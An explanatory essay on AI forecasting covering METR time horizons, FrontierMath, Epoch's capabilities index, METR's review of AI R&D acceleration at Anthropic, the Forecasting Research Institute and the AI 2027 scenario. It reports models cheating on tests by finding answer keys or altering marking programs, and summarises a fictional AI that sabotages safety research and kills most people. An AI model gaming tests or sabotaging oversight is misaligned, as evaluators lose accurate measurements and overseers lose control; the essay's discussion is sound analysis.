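They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, that ranged from a few seconds of work to more than eight hours. They paid people with suitable skills to do the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For tasks without timings, they estimated. Then they gave the same tasks to AI models, several times each, and recorded how often each model succeeded. Success rates fell as the tasks got longer, so for each model they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 100% to 0%, to the logarithm of task length. One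 way to write it is

*P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task and *b* measures how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of 4-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. A task 16 times as long therefore cuts the odds 16-fold, which makes *b* equal to 1. The odds are even halfway between the two lengths on the logarithmic scale, at

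*√(15 × 240) = 60 minutes*

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the 2025 paper, had a 50% horizon of roughly one hour but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes.

The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take a person, not how long an AI can keep working. A model with a one-hour horizon may need only five minutes to finish a task that takes a person an hour, and it will still fail at some tasks that a person could do in ten minutes.

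### Faster growth, noisier figures

Kwa and colleagues found that the longest 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They saw signs of faster growth in 2024 but had data on few models. In January 2026 METR published a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1, with shorter doubling times for recent years. The last column of this table shows how long a one-hour horizon would take to reach 167 hours, about a month of full-time work.

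| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | From one hour to one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days | 3.3 times | 4.3 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | 2.6 years |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.8 years |

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so these trends put month-long tasks in mid-2029, autumn 2027 and the end of 2026.

Even METR's own staff have found the trend hard to predict. In mid-January 2026 the longest horizon was about five hours, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, already half her figure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) did not take this estimate literally, because its 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after the previous leader, so the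 low end would mean almost no progress in that time and the high end would mean a doubling every three weeks.

The interval is so wide because METR has few very long tasks. Timing a 40-hour task means paying a specialist for a week, and METR would need several specialists to get a good average. Cotra notes that many of the long tasks have guessed times instead of measured ones. The best models also now succeed at most of the tasks, so few tasks are left that can distinguish a very good model from a slightly better one. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

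Cheating makes the figures less reliable. A model may find the answer key or alter the program that marks its work. METR can count such an attempt as a failure, count it as a success or leave it out. Each option is defensible, because the model didn't do the task as intended but might have done so if cheating had been impossible. In a hypothetical example, a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, of which four succeed without cheating, three involve cheating and three fail. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success and 57% if METR leaves those attempts out. With *b* equal to 1, the horizons are about 11, 37 and 21 hours. In June 2026 METR warned that its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust.

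### FrontierMath

Epoch AI built FrontierMath because few existing mathematics tests were still difficult for AI models. The best score on MATH, the benchmark in Steinhardt's contest, had passed 90% by the end of 2024. Researchers can't use a test that every good model passes to tell whether the next model is better, and published problems may have appeared in the models' training data.

More than 60 mathematicians wrote new problems for FrontierMath, a benchmark from Epoch AI, which kept most of the problems secret. Many would take a specialist hours or days to solve. Each answer is a number or another object that a computer can check, and is meant to be hard to guess. When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest ones, expected AI to be unable to solve them for at least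 several years.

Six weeks later OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. It then emerged that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and answers. Epoch AI had not told all the contributing mathematicians about this. Besiroglu, then its associate director, said that Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier and that it should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not verify that it hadn't. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had let its model use more computation and the two sets of problems were not identical, so the difference doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated.

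In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, with 50 research-level problems. The best model at the time scored about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, it then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores aren't strictly comparable. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems, and the new Tier 4 had 43 problems instead of 50. But the errors explain little of the rise. If 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and the best model of July 2025 got no credit on any of them, its score on the sound problems would still have been under 9%.

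The result is strong evidence that AI can now solve very hard problems with definite answers. Mathematicians also have to decide which problems are worth solving. FrontierMath doesn't test that skill, which would be hard to assess with automatic marking.

### One scale for many tests

Benchmarks that last little more than a year are a nuisance for forecasters, who want trends over many years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins them together. It combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's ability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

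*score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))*

where *a* measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. This is the same shape as METR's curve, but nobody has to time any people. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once.

For example, if a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.1, a model with an ability of 150 scores 50%, one at 140 scores 27%, and one at 160 scores 73%. Two models that have never taken the same test can still go on the same scale, as long as other models have taken both tests. Epoch AI set the units by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

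Todd reports that Epoch AI sees a faster trend starting in early 2024. He finds this ironic, because people were saying at the time that training larger models had stopped helping. A mixture of benchmarks is less likely to mislead than any single test, since a developer can't easily tune a model to all of them. But the index still favours checkable tasks, as Naam says benchmarks do in his criticism of them.

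The index's units are also hard to interpret, because nobody can say directly what a ten-point gain means or whether the step from 130 to 140 is as large as the step from 150 to 160. Naam cites a rule of thumb that a gain of about five points on the index corresponds to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. The rule is based on the models METR has tested and may not hold for later ones.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

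METR's interest in forecasting came from the fear that AI would speed up AI research. In August 2025 it published a pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, which measured progress by the growth of effective compute. When comparing two models, METR assumed that a team would have about three months to adapt the older algorithms to more compute.

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to look for an acceleration in the company's AI R&D. They saw test scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and data on training compute and staff numbers, and they interviewed about 15 employees. METR published the findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

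METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main evidence it could publish came from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

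That interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Naam favours something like the first explanation and thinks much of the acceleration was Anthropic catching up.

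The LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That is still a considerable acceleration, but separating out the jump matters for forecasts because a jump from building a larger model doesn't repeat every year.

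METR was confident that Anthropic had not simply begun to scale up training compute faster. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, perhaps 80% according to Bot Mutiny, though it called this guess substantially uncertain. If 80% of the extra speed came from AI, progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a company can spend more on experiments and researchers without speeding up the growth of its training runs.

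Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model gave much higher figures, saying on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR has good reason to distrust such answers. In its 2025 randomised trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better than the early-2025 ones in the trial, but the result showed how badly people can judge their own speed. When METR (2026) surveyed technical workers, its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they remembered the trial.

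METR also looked for anything that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments. It found no significant obstacle, but it wasn't confident because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away. Most of METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it harder to argue that their expectations biased the findings. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had not expected one either, and had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

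### Evidence that nobody else can check

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could not overrule the cuts, but it could disclose that Anthropic had made them and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR admitted that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. It added that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trusted METR's honesty might have drawn a different conclusion from the same data.

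Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. Naam called it irresponsible to withhold such evidence while claiming that AI would soon double the company's pace. McCandlish's argument is reasonable for a list of successful research methods but weaker for summary figures, and outsiders can't tell how much of the missing material was of each kind.

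Mother Jones reports that critics also doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. Anthropic has promised six METR staff "employee-like" access, which it could presumably withdraw. However, METR has repeatedly criticised the company in public. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the company's August report. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It also said that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration in AI development, according to KSL's *Anthropic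 rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Horizons on real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam quantifies his objection to benchmarks. Using companies' data on their own research tasks, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for vague or impossible requests and faulty tools. He then uses scores on the capabilities index to estimate that METR's tests would give 80% horizons of roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times longer than the figures from the companies' data.

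Some of this gap comes from timing different people. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the task, and Naam acknowledges that an expert who knows the code could be up to ten times faster. Dividing his gaps by ten would leave a factor of three or four. The longer horizons also depend on the rule of thumb that links the index to METR's scale, so they are not measurements.

Naam puts more weight on growth. A 33-fold gap is only about five doublings, so it would close in 20 months if real horizons doubled every four months. But he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than that between June and October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives success rates for two task lengths, which allow a rough check. The last two rows of this table come from drawing a METR-style curve through the midpoint of each range.

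| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these figures, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The 80% figures are less reliable because they require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than any in the two ranges, but they are consistent with Naam's view that reliability has improved slowly. Which horizon matters depends on the work. A researcher who can quickly spot a bad result gains a lot from an AI that succeeds half the time, but a company that wants to leave AI unsupervised needs success rates well above 80%.

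Company data can also mislead, because researchers choose which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over harder ones as it improves, the success rate will understate its progress. A task's length is only part of what makes it hard. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. The average success rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks, which can change from month to month.

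In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania uses Naam's chart to argue against people who infer very short timelines from benchmark trends. His argument is a fair challenge to anyone who treats a METR horizon as the length of job a company can hand over to AI, but it doesn't refute the finding that AI is improving quickly, which OpenAI's figures also support.

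METR has tried to make its tests more like real work. On 20 November 2026 it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgment. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked the models to design new tests of AI, but its staff found none of them useful. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the poor results on open-ended work.

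## The Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) mostly tests people who make predictions about AI models, whereas METR and Epoch AI test the models themselves. Philip Tetlock and Josh Rosenberg founded FRI with colleagues in 2022 to apply academic research on human judgment to questions that governments and funders care about, and most of its work was soon about AI. Rosenberg is chief executive, and Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, directs research.

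Tetlock's superforecasters were the top 2% of the volunteers he recruited for the intelligence agencies' tournament. According to *Asking Better Questions* (2023), he found that expertise mattered less than how a forecaster thought, including a readiness to change their mind. But the tournament covered politics and economics in the near future, so nobody knew whether superforecasters could also predict AI in 2050.

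Rosenberg also thought that existing forecasting sites attracted few of the experts whom policymakers rely on, and that prediction markets gave traders a reason to keep their arguments to themselves. FRI instead pays experts and superforecasters to answer the same questions and write down their reasons.

### Experts against superforecasters

FRI's first big project, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in separate groups of superforecasters and experts. Finally, FRI merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and everyone debated again and revised their forecasts. FRI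 rewarded participants both for accuracy and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

The two groups did not converge after months of debate. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki, a machine-compiled reference site. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the groups were supposed to converge because the experts had the knowledge and the superforecasters had the skill at prediction. Some later coverage mentions only the higher number. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, for example, gives "near 3 per cent" as the tournament's estimate.

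The strictness of the word "extinction" doesn't seem to explain the gap. In a later study, FRI brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger, and also asked them about a less extreme disaster, in which more than 60% of humans die within a five-year period before 2100. The median worried participant gave this a 32% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

### The first answers

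By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
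| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Someone who was initially undecided between the groups and treated the four results as independent would multiply the ratios between the columns and favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four results depended on the same fast progress in language models, and any one of them alone favours the experts by only 2 to 1 to 4 to 1.

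Across all subjects, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable energy to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters expected $4.50 and the true figure was $7.50. The experts may simply have expected more of technology in general, which would explain why they were more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen.

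Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen, which favoured these rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extended the trend.

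FRI also hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risks by 2100. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either 3% or 0.38%. The next questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists, to which the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

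### Spending, algorithms and a model nobody believed

The tournament also asked about some of the trends that Epoch AI measures. Rose Hadshar, writing with FRI, put the participants' answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model in place of its own defaults and left the other inputs alone. (The tournament had a question on the price of computing too, but it didn't match any input to the model.)

| | Epoch AI | Superforecasters | Experts |
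|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Cost of the largest training run, 2023 or 2024 | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Yearly growth in that cost | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Resulting median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Spending growth affected the dates most, followed closely by algorithms. Several teams thought the spending boom was ending. One noted that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for a few years. Another expected a shortage of text to keep GPT-4 from being much larger than Chinchilla, a 2022 model. A third wondered whether the spending had just been "researchers showing off".

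Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year. This is a 250% annual increase, far above even its own 2023 range. Its estimate for algorithmic progress, about threefold a year, is within that range and above the other two.

The comparison is a little unfair to the participants. Their question about algorithms covered only one old image-recognition test, which few people were still trying to improve on. Their spending forecasts ran to 2050, and growth of 91% a year can't last that long, because the cost of a training run, starting at $60 million, would by then exceed the output of the world economy. Still, $35 million growing by 11% a year reaches only about $530 million in 2050, and $60 million growing 3.5 times a year passes that in under two years.

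The inputs don't explain most of the disagreement, however. With the superforecasters' own inputs, the model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak. When FRI asked them directly, their median was 3.75%. The experts' inputs gave 65%, and their direct answer was 16%. So most participants must have rejected the model itself, and persuading them to accept Epoch AI's growth rates might not have changed their minds much. The superforecasters' small probabilities were also not very stable. During the tournament, their median chance of growth that fast by 2100 was only 2.75%, although the chance by 2100 should be higher than the chance by 2070.

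### A panel that answers every month

The tournament's forecasts stopped a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so they quickly became dated. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which FRI started in the summer of 2025, is meant to avoid this by surveying the same people every month until 2028. Its members include computer scientists, people in the AI industry, 119 policy specialists and 68 economists, most of them professors. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

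*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company heads. About half of the variation came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a few famous mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026. Todd, a panel member, had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7%. He notes that formal validation of the proof could take years.

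In spring 2026 FRI repeated a question from the first survey about how much AI would matter by 2040, on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's average barely changed.

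The same survey asked about AGI and defined it demandingly. To qualify, a system on sale to the public must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median is 2047.

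People quote 2050 as the experts' date for AGI, but it assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, the chance by 2050 is roughly

*0.80 × 0.50 = 40%*

and the overall chance reaches 50% only in the late 2050s. That is much later than Metaculus's date of 2030 for general AI, though the definitions differ a lot.

The panel's record on benchmarks has been poor so far. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A reader objected that the score meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had solved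 three of the 15 between them. That is a good reason not to read much into one result, but the panel has underestimated progress elsewhere too. In April and May 2026, experts, superforecasters and the public all expected METR's longest 80% time horizon to be between 3 and 3.5 hours at the end of the year. METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed.

Todd adds that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but that it had reached $100 billion by July. However, most forecasters correctly expected AI to have had no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

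One LEAP question had a design fault. FRI described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each description. It then reported the answers as probabilities, including a 23% chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) points out that a forecaster who was certain of moderate progress, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would still answer 23% for rapid progress. FRI corrected its report. The AGI question also depends on the panel's opinion, but avoids this fault by asking for a probability.

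### AI systems as forecasters

FRI also tests how well AI systems forecast. Its benchmark, ForecastBench, takes some questions from prediction markets and sites like Metaculus, and generates others automatically from databases of share prices, economic statistics and armed conflicts. Nobody knows the answers when the models reply, so the models can't have memorised them. Since March 2026 FRI has reported the results on a scale where always saying 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. If *B* is the Brier score, the formula

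*100 × (1 − √B)*

has these properties.

In October 2025 superforecasters were still slightly ahead of AI models. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model in their sample, which the formula converts to about 68%. Silver had recently predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to catch up with the best humans, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two.

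Cowen seems to have been right. In early July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that the best humans still had a small lead that would last about six months. Later that month, FRI went further in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputed this in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters had answered their questions in 2024 and hadn't taken part since, so FRI had to use a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer models, and that adjustment gets less reliable every month. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the result, but its objection is sound. One reader thought the comparison was instead unfair to the models, because it set a single model against the median of a crowd of superforecasters. The tournament had shown how much taking the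 median improves forecasts.

ForecastBench also gives forecasters the current market price on its market questions, so a model can do quite well by copying it. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had done worse than the price on these questions. None, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten it. Equal scores on these questions therefore don't show that a model can forecast well without a market price to start from.

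Metaculus compares its professional forecasters with AI systems, or bots, more directly, by having both answer the same new questions in the same season. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) said that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. The table shows the bot team's average score against the professionals. Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the professionals won.

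| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December, calculated that if the teams were equally skilled, a gap at least as large as the summer's would appear by chance about 94% of the time. Four individual professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reported that on 20 August a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone. He works with a company that makes such bots, but a year earlier he had written that they couldn't compete with the best humans. Cup points also partly reward early forecasts,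 which are easier for a program than for a person with a job.

By the end of 2026, the best AI systems were roughly level with the best humans on ordinary questions, and nobody could show which was ahead. Some earlier papers had claimed parity after testing models on events that had already happened. As *AI Forecasting in 2026* explains, information about the outcome can leak into such tests, which is a good reason to distrust those papers.

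Like humans, AI systems are weak at forecasting AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, according to Astral Codex Ten. Some experts regard the string of underestimates as a single correlated mistake that may not continue. Others suspect that the usual method, starting from how often similar things happened in the past, works badly for AI. Telling a model to assume that AI will advance quickly doesn't help much. FRI's researchers say the model just raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what would follow from the assumption.

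Officials and funders also want to know what a policy would change. About a year earlier, FRI had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Even a good conditional forecast may not show cause and effect, because a bad economy could both help that party win and cause a crash. FRI is studying this with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens, which they can't do with the world economy.

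### Was it worth the money?

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, ran a grant programme for forecasting in general, separate from its AI programme. The forecasting programme gave out $15.9 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving closed the programme on 30 March 2026 but kept making its main forecasting grants through other funds, including one for work on transformative AI.

Around then, a forecaster who had been ranked first on Manifold for about a year argued that effective altruists should stop funding forecasting. He estimated that they had spent close to $100 million on it, including tens of millions on FRI, and he could see no important decision that had improved as a result. By contrast, charities can point to hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria. He thought forecasting had survived as part of the movement's culture because it is fun and feels productive.

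Rosenberg replied that much of FRI's influence is private. He said FRI had informed AI companies' policies on when more capable models need stronger safeguards, advised senior US national security officials, and contributed to research at American and British agencies, but he couldn't give details. His clearest public example was a call for proposals in which Open Philanthropy offered money for better AI benchmarks. The 2022 tournament had partly inspired it, because participants expected models to max out most existing benchmarks within a few years and didn't think those scores would settle their disagreements about AI's effects. Rosenberg also argued that FRI's work should be compared with public data from groups like Epoch AI and Our World in Data, whose benefits are just as hard to trace.

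He conceded that the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI progress had underwhelmed him. He said it would be much more useful to identify the experts people should trust, which FRI is trying to do with LEAP. He had also recruited too few people who expect AI to transform the world soon, so FRI couldn't yet test their forecasts properly against everyone else's.

Another reader answered that Rosenberg's defence would be "left mostly empty" if everything about AI were removed. On this view, FRI is really an AI safety organisation and should have to show that it does more good than other uses of AI safety money. Rosenberg agreed that most of FRI's funding goes to AI projects and that funders should compare it with other work on AI. But he thought measuring AI deserved a share of AI safety money alongside technical research and policy.

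The critics are right that private influence is weak evidence for anyone who can't inspect it. Rosenberg says FRI shares the details with its funders, who can judge them, but outsiders can't check whether its advice was good or whether the companies would have done the same without it. One sceptic suggested that FRI might have made the companies' policies worse, because he considered the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk absurd.

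## The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project publishes the forecasts of its own small staff, along with a story and a model to explain them, whereas FRI collects forecasts from hundreds of people. The project's founders used METR's measurements to return to the field's original question of when human-level AI will arrive.

### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo began following AI around 2013 and later worked at AI Impacts. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that his median forecast for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2030 by the end of 2020. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, the story whose training compute figure later matched Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra. He joined OpenAI in 2022, moved his median AGI date to 2027, and left the company in 2024.

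Eli Lifland was a competitive forecaster and, according to the project's staff biographies, ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative. In 2021 his median forecast was 2060, and he generally assumed that people in AI safety leaned towards early dates. He moved it to 2050 in 2022, after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU, then to 2038 by January 2024 and 2035 by the middle of that year. He has forgotten exactly why he made the last change, but thinks it came partly from spending a lot of time with people who expected AI sooner, a kind of influence he had been trying to correct for in 2021.

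### A story with two endings

Lifland wrote the first draft of a scenario in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined them later that year, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Scott Alexander spent much less time on the project, but he rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says Alexander's rewriting probably contributed a great deal to the scenario's success.

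The group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025. *AI 2027* follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, the company's AI helps it research better algorithms 1.5 times as fast. In early 2027, AI is close to doing all of the company's programming, and China steals its best model. The AI keeps improving itself, and within about a year it is far better than the best humans at every mental task. It has also developed goals of its own, and staff notice that it seems to be sabotaging their safety research. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down.

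AI 2027 has two endings. In one, the developers keep racing, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, they slow down for a few months, switch to a safer way of building AI, and keep control of it. The group thought the race ending was more likely. It wrote the happier one partly to show what success might look like, and partly so that readers wouldn't think the group was certain of disaster.

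They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They tried not to choose the most likely event at every step, because that makes a story too uneventful. Suppose some dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month. It probably won't happen in any particular month, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is

*1 − 0.97²⁴ ≈ 52%*

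Lifland thinks they probably should have included more such events, although critics would then have picked on each one as far-fetched.

### From a time horizon to a date

The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgment. In 2024 he thought AI was already very good at most things except long tasks, which require it to plan, notice its mistakes and try something else. Developers had done little training on such tasks, so he thought a few more orders of magnitude of that training might be enough. By the time the scenario came out, his median had moved to 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year and because changing it would have been annoying. He suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

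Lifland did most of the formal modelling near the end. The modelling changed the spacing of some events, but he says he did it mainly to explain the group's reasoning, so it isn't independent support for the date in the title.

The AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) predicts when a company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task its best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The next milestone is an AI that also beats the best human researchers at choosing and interpreting experiments, and the last is superintelligence. The project starts with coding because AI that automates AI research could improve itself quickly.

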